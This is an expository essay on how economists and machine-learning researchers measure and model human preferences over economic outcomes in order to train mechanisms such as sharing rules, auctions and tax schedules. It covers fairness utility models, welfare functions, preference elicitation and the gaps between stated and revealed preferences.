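# Modelling Human Preferences over Economic Outcomes: Stated Preferences, Revealed Preferences and the Training of Economic Mechanisms

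## Mechanisms, preferences and the ways of measuring them

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that determines who gets what based on what participants do or report. Tax schedules, auctions, voting systems and arrangements for sharing a common fund are all mechanisms. Whoever sets the rule is called the social planner. The planner is usually a person or an institution, but researchers have also begun to train neural networks to produce rules that score well on some measure. If the measure is to reflect what people want, it has to draw on evidence of their preferences, which economists gather through surveys, choices with money at stake, and votes. These methods often give different results, so networks trained on different kinds of evidence can produce different rules.

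The formal idea of a mechanism comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 economics prize for it. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), he defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a central point, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Bids, ballots and coins dropped into a shared pot are all messages in this sense.

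### Four people and a fund

Suppose four people hold ten coins each and decide how many to pay into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a rule then shares it out. The experiments in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) are based on this game.

Under equal sharing, if everyone pays in everything, the 40 coins become 64 and each person ends with 16. But each coin paid in returns only 0.4 coins (1.6 divided by four) to the person who paid it. Someone who keeps all ten coins while the others pay in ends with 22, and the others drop to 12. Economists call this a social dilemma because the group does best when everyone contributes, but each member does best by holding back. The dilemma disappears if each person gets back 1.6 times what they paid in, because holding back then only loses them money.

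That second rule looks less attractive when people start with unequal amounts. Koster and colleagues also ran games in which one player received ten coins and the other three received two each. The table shows what the players would hold at the end under three sharing rules, assuming the three poorer players always contribute all their coins.

| Sharing rule | Richer player pays in all 10 coins | Richer player pays in nothing |
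|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.4 for each player | 12.4 for the richer player, 2.4 for each of the others |
| In proportion to coins paid in | 16 for the richer player, 3.2 for each of the others | 10 for the richer player, 3.2 for each of the others |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins paid in | 6.4 for each player | 10 for the richer player, 3.2 for each of the others |

The Gini coefficient is the usual measure of the inequality in such a table. It is the average difference between the holdings of two people picked at random from the group, where the same person can be picked twice, divided by twice the group's mean holding. For starting endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, six of the sixteen ordered pairs differ, each by 8 coins, so the average difference is 3. The mean is 4, so the coefficient is 3 divided by 8, or 0.375, which Koster and colleagues round to 0.38 and liken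 to the inequality of present-day Russia. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount. It is highest when one person has everything, reaching 0.75 in a group of four and close to 1 in a large population.

Equal shares reduce the Gini coefficient to zero if the richer player contributes everything. But that player has no reason to, since keeping the coins yields 12.4 instead of 6.4. If the player keeps them, the Gini coefficient goes back up to 0.38 and the group holds 19.6 coins instead of 25.6. A planner who wants equality therefore cannot choose a rule by its formula alone, and also has to know how people will play under it.

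### Why preferences are private

When people are asked what they want, they can often gain by misreporting it. The Nobel Prize summary gives the example of a joint project whose beneficiaries claim that it is worth little to them so that they pay less of the cost. Whether misreporting benefits them depends on the mechanism's rules, and the standard illustration is a sealed-bid auction with two bidders. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of learned mechanisms in PNAS, opens with this example.

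Suppose Ana values a painting at 80 and thinks Ben's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Under a first-price rule, the higher bidder wins and pays that bid, so Ana would gain nothing by winning with an honest bid of 80. If Ben bids half his value, his bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. A bid of b (up to 50) then wins with probability b/50 and gains Ana 80 − b if it wins. Her expected gain is (80 − b) × b/50, which peaks at b = 40. Bidding half one's value is the best response to an opponent who does the same, and the seller sees two bids that both understate the bidders' values.

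Under a second-price rule, the higher bidder still wins but pays the other person's bid. Ana's bid now determines only whether Ana wins. If Ben bids 60, any bid above 60 gets Ana the painting for 60, a gain of 20, while a bid of 50 loses the auction and forgoes that gain. If Ben bids 90, a truthful bid of 80 loses the auction at no cost, while a bid of 95 wins it at a loss of 10. Ana can never do better than by bidding 80. Economists call a rule with this property incentive compatible. By contrast, as Tacchetti and colleagues point out, giving the object to the highest bidder at a price fixed beforehand encourages people to overstate how much they value it.

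The second-price trick does not work for every problem. In the Nobel summary's main example, Erika may sell a piano to Peter, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Both name a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Erika gains by naming a price above what the piano is worth to her, and Peter by naming one below what it is worth to him. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best they can do is trade only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to Peter than to Erika. Some worthwhile trades therefore fail, but economists have proved that no other voluntary mechanism would do better on average.

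### A number to aim at

Economists can derive the best rule mathematically for simple auctions, but Tacchetti and colleagues note that even the case of two bidders and two items is only partly solved. Machine learning searches for a good rule instead. A program simulates a candidate rule represented by a neural network, computes a score, adjusts the network's parameters to raise the score, and repeats this many times. An instruction such as "share the fund fairly" is not enough for the program to work out how to adjust the parameters. It needs a training objective, a quantity that is higher for some rules than for others.

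The designer has to choose which quantity to optimise, because the method does not determine it. The Nobel Prize's *Mechanism design theory* lists social welfare, trading profit, a fair allocation of resources and a sound environment among the possible goals. In the fund game, a planner could maximise the total number of coins, minimise the Gini coefficient, or weigh the two against each other. Koster and colleagues trained their network to win players' votes, so that the players' preferences would replace the researchers' own idea of fairness.

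An objective of that kind requires a model of people, which Tacchetti and colleagues see as the main difficulty. Simulated participants who maximise their own income are easy to build, but people rely on rules of thumb, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and respond to how an option is framed. They may also react differently to an automated system than to one that humans designed. Errors in modelling people matter in practice. Tacchetti and colleagues cite a simulated economy in which a learned planner set marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% on lower incomes, which hardly any government would consider. They add that calculated optimal rates can range from about 20% to about 80%, depending on how strongly the modeller assumes income responds to tax.

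The obvious remedy is to measure real people, but training with people in the loop is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore collect a batch of human play under some earlier rule and train neural networks, called virtual players, to imitate it. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a paradox in this approach, since finding a good mechanism requires a good model of people, but gathering the data for a good model requires the mechanism. Imitation also misses sudden shifts in a whole group's behaviour, such as the jump in telephone adoption once enough people own telephones. The alternative is to infer each person's underlying goals and predict behaviour from them. But people seldom play the strategies that would distinguish one set of goals from another, so several sets can fit the same data.

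As in auctions, participants who know that their behaviour will train the planner may change it to influence the result. Even with perfect measurements, somebody would have to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them when they conflict. Majority rule, which Koster and colleagues used, can override a minority with a legitimate complaint.

This account concerns both how people will act under a rule and which results they want. A model can be good at predicting how people will act but bad at identifying which results they want. Data on how people play will help with predicting their actions, but identifying the results they want depends on what evidence one accepts as showing a preference.

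### Four differences between measurements

Ways of measuring preferences differ partly in whether a person states a preference ("people who pay in more should get more back") or chooses between options. A statement can include reasons and conditions, and can cover cases that nobody has yet set up. A choice shows only that the person took one option over the others on offer.

Measurements also differ in their stakes. The answer to a hypothetical question has no consequences, while the answer to an incentivised one has real consequences for someone, usually in money. In *Consequentiality and contingent values*, Poe and Vossler (2009) follow the economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves in arguing that what matters is whether respondents think their answers might influence a decision they care about. A survey that could shape policy has stakes in this sense even if no money changes hands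 on the day. Poe and Vossler therefore reject the conventional split between hypothetical survey answers and real payments, on which people overstate in surveys what they would pay. *Bridging the Gap between the Field and the Lab*, an experiment with advisory referenda, supports their argument. Bias appeared when votes were hypothetical or participants thought them inconsequential, but not when participants thought their votes counted.

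People don't always answer honestly when real money is at stake. Ana, for example, bid half her true value in the first-price auction. A binding yes-or-no vote produces more honest answers. Poe and Vossler report that truthful voting is the best strategy when the result binds everybody and the vote does not affect which other proposals people later face. They pool four laboratory studies in which the experimenters gave each participant a known cash value for a project and a known cost. Of 603 votes, 556 (92.2%) matched the voter's financial interest, and most of the exceptions came where little money separated the two options. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a mechanism on votes between two rules. But if voters expect to live under later rules trained on their ballots, their votes do affect later proposals, and truthful voting may no longer be the best strategy.

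Preferences also differ in their object, which may be an outcome, a rule or a government policy. Someone might think 25.6 coins are best divided equally, at 6.4 each, but vote against equal sharing as a rule because they expect the richer player to stop contributing. A person might also favour both the outcome and the rule in a game but oppose a similar tax because they distrust the government that would collect it.

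People's own stake in the outcome also matters. A player in the fund game has money at stake, and one who starts with ten coins has different interests from one who starts with two. An impartial spectator divides money between other people and gains nothing from the choice. In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) put spectators in charge of a real person's monthly earnings, with amounts from $500 to $5,700.

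Many reported gaps between what people say and what they do involve several of these differences at once. Funk (2016) compared the results of 184 Swiss referenda with surveys in which citizens told an interviewer, after the ballot, how they had voted. The policy was the same in both, but the survey recorded a statement instead of a choice, carried no stakes, and lacked the privacy of the ballot. Funk was interested in the loss of privacy. Rodemeier and Sun (2026), in *Revealed Preference for Redistribution and the Role of Government*, found that Americans' paid transfers imply far more progressive taxes than the policies they vote for. Giving money to a poorer person and voting for a tax differ in object, since the tax passes through the government, and Rodemeier and Sun attribute the gap to this difference. The two also differ in stakes, because a single ballot rarely decides an election,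 and for most voters in position, because the voter's own tax bill depends on the result.

Comparisons that vary only the stakes give quite different results. Hufe and Weishaar gave people the same kind of fairness problem with and without a real person's pay depending on the answer, and the results were nearly identical. *Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda* (Johnston and Joglekar, 2005) compared survey choices with later binding votes in identical contexts and found no sign of hypothetical bias. Two studies cannot show that stakes never matter, but they make it risky to attribute a gap like Rodemeier and Sun's to the lack of real stakes.

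### What counts as "stated" and "revealed"

Researchers disagree on whether a vote is a stated or a revealed preference. In the fund game, players tried two sharing rules and then voted for the one they wanted to play again for more money. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the network trained on those votes as maximising "stated human preferences". Funk instead calls the survey answer the stated preference and the ballot the revealed one. Deacon and Shapiro (1975) had already described votes as revealing preferences in the title of their paper, *Private Preference for Collective Goods Revealed Through Voting on Referenda*. Rodemeier and Sun treat the paid transfers as the revealed preferences and find it puzzling that the votes do not match them.

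Some of this confusion comes from the subject itself, because a ballot or a bid is both a message and a choice between options. It helps to define the terms by form alone. A stated preference is what a person says or writes that they want, whether or not money depends on it. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from the options a person chooses. By these definitions, the players' votes are revealed preferences. They are a different kind of evidence from a spectator's choice about a stranger's pay, because the players are choosing a rule and have their own money at stake.

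## Mathematical models of fairness and welfare preferences

A program that searches for a good rule will try rules nobody has voted on and produce outcomes nobody has faced, so a record of past choices is not enough. Researchers therefore use a formula that gives every outcome a number, usually called its utility. They choose the formula's general form in advance, then adjust its parameters until it reproduces the choices people made. Anything the form leaves out will be missing from the training objective, however many choices they collect.

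### Caring about the gap

Suppose someone can either keep 8 coins while a stranger gets 2, or split the money equally at 5 each. A person who cared only about money would keep the 8, but many people split. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), explained such choices with a dislike of inequality. For two people, their formula is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

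where x is the person's own payoff and y is the other person's. The parameter α, often called envy, measures how much it hurts to have less than the other person. The parameter β, often called guilt, measures how much it hurts to have more. An equal split has a utility of 5, since there is no gap. Keeping 8 leaves a gap of 6, so its utility is 8 − 6β, and the equal split wins once β exceeds 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 because handing over one coin costs one coin and narrows the gap by two.

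Envy affects whether people accept unequal offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Accepting 2 coins out of 10 has a utility of 2 − 6α, so anyone whose α is above one third would reject the offer. Fehr and Schmidt used the offers and rejections in such games to choose plausible distributions of α (envy) and β (guilt). They set α at 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for the remaining 10%. They set β at 0 for 30%, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%, so four people in ten would choose the equal split. They also assumed that nobody's guilt exceeds their envy. In larger groups, each person compares their payoff with everyone else's and the formula averages the gaps.

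Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.47 for the envy parameter, α, and 0.33 for the guilt parameter, β. People are therefore averse to inequality on average. However, the model assumes that envy is at least as strong as guilt, and envy exceeded guilt in only about 40% of the cases where researchers estimated both.

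The averages can also mislead. At the average β of 0.33, keeping 8 coins has a utility of about 6, and splitting equally has a utility of 5. A planner who gave every simulated person the average parameters would therefore predict that nobody splits equally, even if 40% of real people did.

Because the formula is linear, it predicts that a person who can give away any part of a sum will give either nothing or exactly half. But Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in which about 60% of people gave something in between, and they suggest a nonlinear version in which each extra unit of advantage bothers people more than the last.

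### Caring about the total and the worst-off

People who split equally may not mind inequality as such. They may simply want to help someone who has less. To separate the two motives, Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), wrote utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs:

U = (1 − ρ)x + ρy for a person who is ahead

U = (1 − σ)x + σy for a person who is behind

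Fehr and Schmidt's formula is the special case in which ρ equals β and σ equals −α. The choice between 8–2 and 5–5 depends only on ρ, so it cannot distinguish the two theories, which differ in σ. People who dislike inequality have a negative σ and would pay to reduce a richer person's payoff, while people who care about the total, and especially about whoever has least, have a σ of zero or more.

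Charness and Rabin asked people to choose between an outcome in which they and another person each got 400 and one in which they got 400 and the other person got 750. An inequality-averse person would choose the equal outcome, but 69% chose to let the other person have 750. About half still did so when it cost them 25. Across all the two-player games, the best estimates were 0.42 for ρ, the average weight participants put on the payoff of someone who had less than they did, and almost exactly zero for σ, the average weight they put on the payoff of someone who had more.

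The results may depend partly on who took part. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of the field, compares studies that sorted people into types by their choices. Inequality-averse people made up 7% to 12% of the student samples but 23% to 68% of the samples from the wider population. Selfish people were much more common among students. Parameters estimated from students are therefore a doubtful basis for a rule meant for everyone.

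Neither formula in its basic form accounts for how an outcome came about. Fehr and Charness describe an ultimatum game in which the proposer could offer only 8–2 or 5–5. Responders rejected 8–2 in 44% of cases, but in only 18% when the proposer had no alternative to it. The payoffs were identical, so payoffs alone cannot explain the difference. Charness and Rabin added a term that reduces the weight on the other person's payoff after that person has behaved selfishly. In one of their games, 48% of people were willing to give up 25 so that the other player could have 750, but only 7% were willing if the other player had first turned down an outcome that gave each of them 550. People may likewise resent a payout under one sharing rule that they would accept under another, if they think the planner passed up a fairer option.

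### How the income arose

In these games the experimenter supplies the money, so nobody has a special claim to it, but most real income comes from a mixture of work, choices and luck. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), ran an experiment to find out which of these factors people think should count when income is divided. They gave 96 students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each to invest. Chance determined whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. Working in pairs, each student then proposed how to divide what the two had produced.

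Suppose player 1 invests 200 kroner that quadruple to 800, and player 2 invests 100 that double to 200. The pair has 1,000 kroner to divide, and three common principles of fairness imply different divisions.

| Principle | Player 1's fair income | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Half the total | 500 |
| Libertarian | Whatever player 1 produced | 800 |
| Liberal egalitarian | The same share of the total as player 1's share of the investment | 667 |

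Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for how much they invest but not for the rate of return, which depends on luck. In the fund game, sharing equally is strictly egalitarian, and sharing in proportion to the number of coins each player paid in is libertarian. Sharing in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that each player paid in is liberal egalitarian, because players did not choose how many coins they started with.

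Self-interest makes these principles hard to observe. Cappelen and colleagues assumed that a person who takes t from a total of X, and thinks m would be fair, has the utility

U = t − k(t − m)² / 2X

where k is the weight the person puts on fairness. The best choice is to take m + X/k, so someone with a high k takes little more than the fair amount and someone with a low k takes everything. For a total of 1,000, the estimates imply that a typical participant who believed in an equal split would keep 650.

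Fair offers average half the total under all three principles, because whatever a principle gives one player it takes from the other. The average offer therefore cannot be used to identify which principle people hold, so Cappelen and colleagues used the way offers changed with investments and rates of return. They estimated that 43.5% of participants were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. A later experiment with Norwegian and German students, which Fehr and Charness report, put the shares at 22.5%, 42.5% and 35%. The method can sort people only among the principles the researchers listed. Strong inequality aversion, for example, is not one of the three. Under it, player 1 should get 550, because an equal split of the output would leave the bigger investor with less money overall.

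Holding people responsible for effort also requires a view of what counts as effort. Someone who expects discrimination has less reason to work hard, so low effort can result from bad luck. Fehr and Charness cite several experiments in which most people judged merit by performance alone, even after learning that opportunities had been unequal. A planner who copies these judgements will also ignore the effect of unequal opportunities on effort.

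### A score for everyone

The formulas so far describe what one person wants, but a planner needs a score for the whole group. The simplest candidate is the sum of everyone's utilities. If people are inequality-averse, this sum can fall even when one person gains money and nobody loses any. Suppose the planner can give a free coin to the richer of two people. The richer person's utility rises by 1 − β and the poorer person's falls by α. If β is 0.25 and α is 1, the sum falls by 0.25, so a planner maximizing the sum would throw the coin away. People's choices can show that they feel envy, but whether a planner should act on it is an ethical question.

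Economists usually avoid the problem by applying a social welfare function to the incomes themselves. The most common is the isoelastic function, which adds up

c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

over everyone in the group, where c is a person's income or consumption. (When η is exactly 1, the logarithm of c takes its place.) One more dollar for a person then has a welfare weight of c^(−η), which falls as income rises if η is above zero. The parameter η, called inequality aversion, determines how fast it falls.

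Suppose a planner thinks $100 for a household on $20,000 is worth as much as $300 for a household on $80,000. A dollar then counts three times as much for the poorer household, which has a quarter of the income, so the parameter η must satisfy 4^η = 3. This gives η = ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79. If η were 0, a dollar would count the same for everyone and the planner would maximise total income. If η were 1, a dollar would count four times as much for the poorer household. As η grows without limit, only the poorest person counts.

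The function also shows how many coins a planner would give up for equality. In the fund game, if everyone contributes and the fund is shared in proportion to the coins paid in, the richer player ends up with 16 coins and the other three with 3.2 each. With η at 0, that outcome is as good as everyone having the average of 6.4 coins. With η at 0.79, it is as good as 5.05 coins each, and with η at 1, 4.79 each. A planner with an η of 0.79 would therefore give up as many as about 5.4 of the group's 25.6 coins to have the rest shared equally.

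Minimising the Gini coefficient gives no such limit. If the richer player keeps all ten coins instead of contributing them, they end with 10 instead of 16, and the others still have 3.2 each. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.38 to 0.26 even though nobody has gained. The isoelastic function ranks the outcomes in the opposite order, because its value rises whenever anyone has more and nobody has less.

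Researchers can estimate η by finding the exchange rate at which a person is indifferent between giving money to a richer household and giving it to a poorer one. Many assume a value of 1, but the measurements in *Who Should Get Money?* (Capozza and Srinivasan, 2024) imply 0.3 to 0.6 for the United States. Economists also use the same curve to describe how much individuals value their own income. In a simulated economy that Tacchetti and colleagues review, the workers maximised isoelastic utility, while the planner maximised total income multiplied by a measure of equality. An η that describes how workers behave need not be the right one for judging how well a society is doing.

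### Weights set by views on fairness

Two people with the same income have the same isoelastic weight, even if one earned the money and the other won it in a lottery. Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, let the planner set each person's weight directly, based on anything the planner considers relevant to fairness, including where the income came from. To judge a small reform, the planner multiplies each person's gain or loss by that person's weight and adds the results. A tax system is optimal if no small reform that leaves the budget balanced has a positive total.

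If a worker and a lottery winner each have $50,000, moving $100 from the winner to the worker leaves weighted welfare essentially unchanged under isoelastic weights. If the planner instead gives the worker a weight of 1 and the winner a weight of 0.5, the transfer produces a weighted gain of 100 − 50 = 50, so the planner should make it. According to Saez and Stantcheva, suitable weights can represent libertarianism, equality of opportunity or a concern for poverty within the same tax formulas.

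For a tax that depends only on income, the planner needs only the average weight at each income level. Capozza and Srinivasan point out that people with different principles can arrive at the same averages. One person may favour the poor because an extra dollar helps them more, and another because more of them come from disadvantaged backgrounds. These two people would agree about every income tax but could disagree about a rule that also used parents' income, and a learned mechanism may well have access to such information.

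One difficulty with training a network this way is that Saez and Stantcheva's tax formulas, as they explained in a 2013 draft, no longer come from maximising an objective function. An economist can check small changes to an existing tax system without such a function, but training consists of thousands of small changes that may lead far from the starting point. Sher (2021) argues that judgements about small reforms add up to judgements between very different tax systems, and that these larger judgements are inconsistent unless the weights have a utilitarian structure, as isoelastic weights do. A program that followed non-utilitarian weights step by step might not be raising any single score, and could return to a tax system it had already left.

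Another possibility is to put the fairness principle into the score, for instance by penalising the distance between what people get and what they ought to get. The program would then have one consistent objective, but it might reject a change that benefits everyone if the change moved people further from their fair shares. Economists are reluctant to give up the Pareto principle, the rule that a change that benefits everyone is an improvement. Generalised weights are appealing partly because they keep this rule, but Sher suggests that economists who want to represent broader values should reconsider the rule.

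### From comparisons to scores

People often choose differently when they face the same choice twice, and different people choose differently from each other. A formula that always picks the option with the higher utility would be wrong as soon as one person deviated from it. Random-utility models predict probabilities instead. In the logistic version, the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is

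P = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(U₁ − U₂)))

where λ is the precision of the choices. If λ is 0, people choose at random. The larger it is, the more reliably they pick the option with the higher utility. Researchers search for the values of λ and the utility parameters that make the observed choices most probable.

Charness and Rabin estimated their parameters this way and found a λ of 0.014. In one of their choices, a person could take 400 for each player, or 375 for themselves and 750 for the other player. The formula gives these options utilities of 400 and about 370. Multiplying the difference of 30 by 0.014 gives 0.42, which predicts that about 60% of people will choose the equal split. When the other player had made no earlier move, between 50% and 52% chose it.

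The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve without a formula for utility. Each option has a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often one beats the other. If 75% of people prefer rule A to rule B, their scores must differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If 75% also prefer B to rule C, the scores of A and C must differ by about 2.2, so 90% should prefer A to C, which researchers can check. If most people preferred C to A, no set of scores would fit all three results.

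The logistic curve follows from assuming that random noise from an extreme-value distribution is added to each option's utility and that the person takes the option with the highest total. The noise is equally variable for every option and independent across options, even those that closely resemble each other. Suppose people are evenly divided between 5–5 and 8–2, and the experimenter adds a second 8–2 option in which a different stranger gets the 2 coins. The model predicts that each option will attract a third of people, but about half would probably still choose the equal split.

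The model also treats disagreement as error. If 60% of people firmly prefer one rule and 40% firmly prefer another, the fitted scores are the same as if everyone slightly preferred the first rule and chose carelessly. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that their noise term is only a crude substitute for differences between people. Cappelen and colleagues address part of the problem by letting both the fairness principle and its weight vary between people, and using noise only for the remaining variation.

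Scores fitted to individuals' choices are hard to add up meaningfully, because they reflect how consistently each person chooses, not how much the outcome matters to them. Suppose one person picks the equal split 95% of the time and another picks the 8–2 split 75% of the time. With λ fixed at 1, the first person's scores differ by 2.9 and the second's by 1.1, so the sum favours the equal split. But the second person may care just as much and have been less attentive.

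### Predicting behaviour with and without a utility

A planner can predict how people will act under a rule by calculating what someone with a fitted utility function would do, or by using virtual players, which don't need a utility function. A virtual player receives the situation a person faced, such as their endowment and what the others contributed in the previous round, and produces a probability for each possible contribution. Training raises the probability of the contribution the person made.

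Training a model to imitate people captures habits that a utility formula would miss. In the experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, for instance, 184 of 190 proposals were multiples of 100 kroner. A network trained on such data would reproduce the round numbers without anyone explaining them, whereas the researchers had to build a restricted menu of amounts into their model.

Imitation is less reliable when the rule changes. Suppose all the recorded games used equal sharing, and people gradually stopped contributing. A new rule that returns 1.6 coins for every coin paid in would give people good reason to contribute everything. A network trained only on equal sharing would have no basis for predicting this change, and would probably keep contributing less and less. Recording games under several rules helps the network predict play under similar rules. But a planner in training searches for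 rules with unusually high scores, and some rules may score highly only because the virtual players behave unrealistically under them.

A fitted utility gives a reasoned prediction for a new rule, but its accuracy depends on people having the same preferences in the new setting. Fehr and Schmidt tested this roughly by applying their ultimatum-game parameters to other games. In a common-fund game with four players, they predicted that almost everyone would contribute nothing, and 73% of people did so. When players could pay to punish each other, they calculated that about 61% of groups could sustain full cooperation, and roughly 80% of people cooperated fully. Their predictions matched the large effect of punishment, but not the exact numbers.

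Other evidence suggests that the parameters shift with the situation. Fehr and Charness report average envy of 0.27 when one person divides money, but 0.73 in games where players respond to each other and may see one another as opponents. Using an envy estimate from the first kind of task to predict behaviour in the second would therefore underestimate retaliation.

Even the right utility function may not be enough to predict what people will do. In the fund game with equal sharing and equal endowments, holding back one coin gains a player 0.6 coins but puts that player one coin ahead of everyone else, so a player whose β is above 0.6 will contribute if the others do. If the others contribute nothing, paying in a coin costs the same player 0.6 coins and leaves them behind, so they keep everything. Four such players could contribute all their coins or none, depending on what they expect each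 other to do. The modeller has to add an assumption about those expectations, and Tacchetti and colleagues note that people often reason less far ahead about others than standard theory requires.

A fitted utility can also serve as the planner's target, unlike a network that only imitates play. This use assumes that people's actions reflect what they want. If a player keeps ten coins because the instructions were confusing, the estimate will include a selfish preference that the player never had, and the planner will be trained to satisfy it.

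## Theory: why what people say and what they choose can differ

Confusing instructions are only one reason why people's choices may not reflect what they want. What people say can also mislead, often for other reasons, and fixing one problem can make another worse. For instance, when answers have financial consequences, careless generosity costs people money, but they also have a reason to lie.

### Values mixed with beliefs

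Suppose a tax would take one dollar from each voter and send it to poor households. Mara thinks a dollar for the poor is worth $1.50 of her own money, but she expects only half of the tax to reach them, so each dollar of tax is worth only 75 cents to her. Tom expects all of it to reach them but values a dollar for the poor at 75 cents. Both vote against the tax, and their votes do not show which of them cares more about the poor.

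The difference matters if a new mechanism can move money without loss. Mara would support its transfers if she trusted it, but Tom would still oppose them. A network trained on their votes would treat the two as identical. Votes on policies are especially prone to this problem because voters have to guess what a policy will do.

Private financial decisions also reflect both values and beliefs. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) point out in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that American workers on average rate their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund. So a worker who puts all her retirement savings into that stock may dislike risk but misjudge it. A household that saves little may care little about the future, or may underestimate its future medical bills.

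A survey can avoid some of this by asking about the outcome itself, for example whether Mara would give up a dollar if all of it reached the poor. Researchers can also measure beliefs separately. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes Kőszegi and Rabin's method of inferring beliefs from bets. If Mara would rather bet on a coin toss than on most of the tax reaching the poor, she must think there is less than an even chance that most of it will. The researcher can then work out how she would have voted with correct beliefs, but only if they know how much of the money actually reaches the poor.

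### Strategic answers

People who know that an answer will affect what they get have a reason to misstate their preferences, as bidders do in a first-price auction. Suppose three players must choose between sharing rules A and B. Rule A is worth 30 coins more than B to Ana and 20 more to Ben, but 40 less to Cleo. If the planner adds up their honest reports, A wins by 10 coins. Cleo can reverse the result by claiming that A is worth 60 less to her.

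Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments remove this temptation by charging each person for the loss that their report imposes on everyone else. Without Ana's report, B would win, because Cleo's 40 exceeds Ben's 20. Ana's report therefore costs the other two a net 20 coins, so she pays 20 and keeps 10 of her gain. Ben pays 10 by the same reasoning. Cleo's honest report does not change the outcome, so she pays nothing. If she claimed 60, B would win and she would avoid a loss of 40, but she would have to pay the 50 coins that Ana and Ben lose. The second-price auction is the special case of VCG in which the group decides who gets a single object.

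These payments do not suit every problem. In the example, the planner collects 30 coins, and returning them in a way that depends on the reports would give people a new reason to misreport. The method also adds up values in money, so it counts a coin the same for a rich player as for a poor one, as a planner with zero inequality aversion (η = 0) would. Finally, it assumes that players care only about their own coins. A player with Fehr and Schmidt's envy or guilt would also care what the others pay, which the player's own report can change.

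VCG payments normally require people to put a price on every outcome. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) replaced the prices with pairwise comparisons. In their main example, an electricity operator needs households to cut or shift their consumption. It repeatedly asks each household which of two adjustments it prefers, and estimates the household's costs from the answers with the Bradley–Terry model. It then chooses the cheapest overall plan and pays each household the amount by which its participation lowers the others' estimated costs.

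Under this payment rule, a household does best when the estimated total cost is lowest, so it can gain from lying only to the extent that the estimates are wrong. Landolt and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this gain is within a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of questions per household. Asking four times as many questions therefore halves the bound. In a simulation with 1,000 questions, a household that overstated its costs gained up to $0.22 when the operator paid the inferred costs, but at most $0.03 with VCG payments. If the operator alternates between asking questions and applying what it has learned, the average gain from lying falls towards zero over the rounds.

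The proof assumes that costs are a weighted sum of features the planner already knows, and that people answer with the random errors of the Bradley–Terry model at a known level of precision. If a household answered with twice the precision the planner expected, its costs would appear to be twice as high as they are. Both assumptions are harder to defend for views on fairness than for the discomfort of a cold room. The payments would also be a problem in a redistribution game, because they would change the distribution that people are voting on.

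People have a reason to answer strategically when their answers have consequences for them, so strategic answering is a bigger problem for incentivised votes than for anonymous hypothetical questions. Concern for one's image usually distorts answers to the hypothetical questions more than it distorts the votes.

### Looking good

Suppose Lena values a stranger's gain of $5 at $3, and values appearing generous at $1. If a survey asks whether she would give a stranger $5, saying yes costs her nothing and makes her look good. With real money she would keep the $5, because giving it away is worth only $4 to her. But if a researcher is watching and appearing generous is now worth $3 to her, giving is worth $6 and she will hand over the money. Beshears and colleagues point out that people use both words and actions to send signals about themselves.

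Real stakes discourage people from signalling generosity only if they pay for the signal themselves. An impartial spectator who moves real money from a rich stranger to a poor one can look generous without spending any of their own.

Douglas Bernheim, an economist at Stanford, described signs of such distortion in a 2016 review of how to judge welfare when choices are inconsistent. In pilot surveys he ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but many rated earlier periods of their lives that low. Bernheim and Andreoni also asked one group how happy they would feel after some misfortune, and another how happy they would say they were. The second group gave significantly higher figures, so people seem to know that they present themselves as happier than they are.

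Anonymity removes the incentive to impress others, but people also want to think well of themselves. Bernheim notes that an aversion to lying does not stop people from giving a flattering answer they have come to believe.

Participants may also try to please the researcher. Someone who has answered several questions about inequality may guess that the researcher hopes for equal splits, and may choose them if little money is involved. If this raises everyone's measured generosity by the same amount, a comparison between two groups will still be accurate, but the estimate a planner would use, of how much people care about equality, will be too high.

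### Preferences made up on the spot

The explanations so far assume that each person has a definite preference that a measurement fails to capture. But people may not have one until they have to choose or answer a question. Bernheim thinks that they weigh up the many aspects of their experience only then, and that the weights depend on what the situation brings to mind.

Infante and colleagues recount a well-known experiment with coffee mugs that shows how large the effect can be. Some students said whether they would choose a mug or various sums of money. Others first received the mug and then said whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. The usual explanation is that people feel losing a mug more strongly than gaining one.

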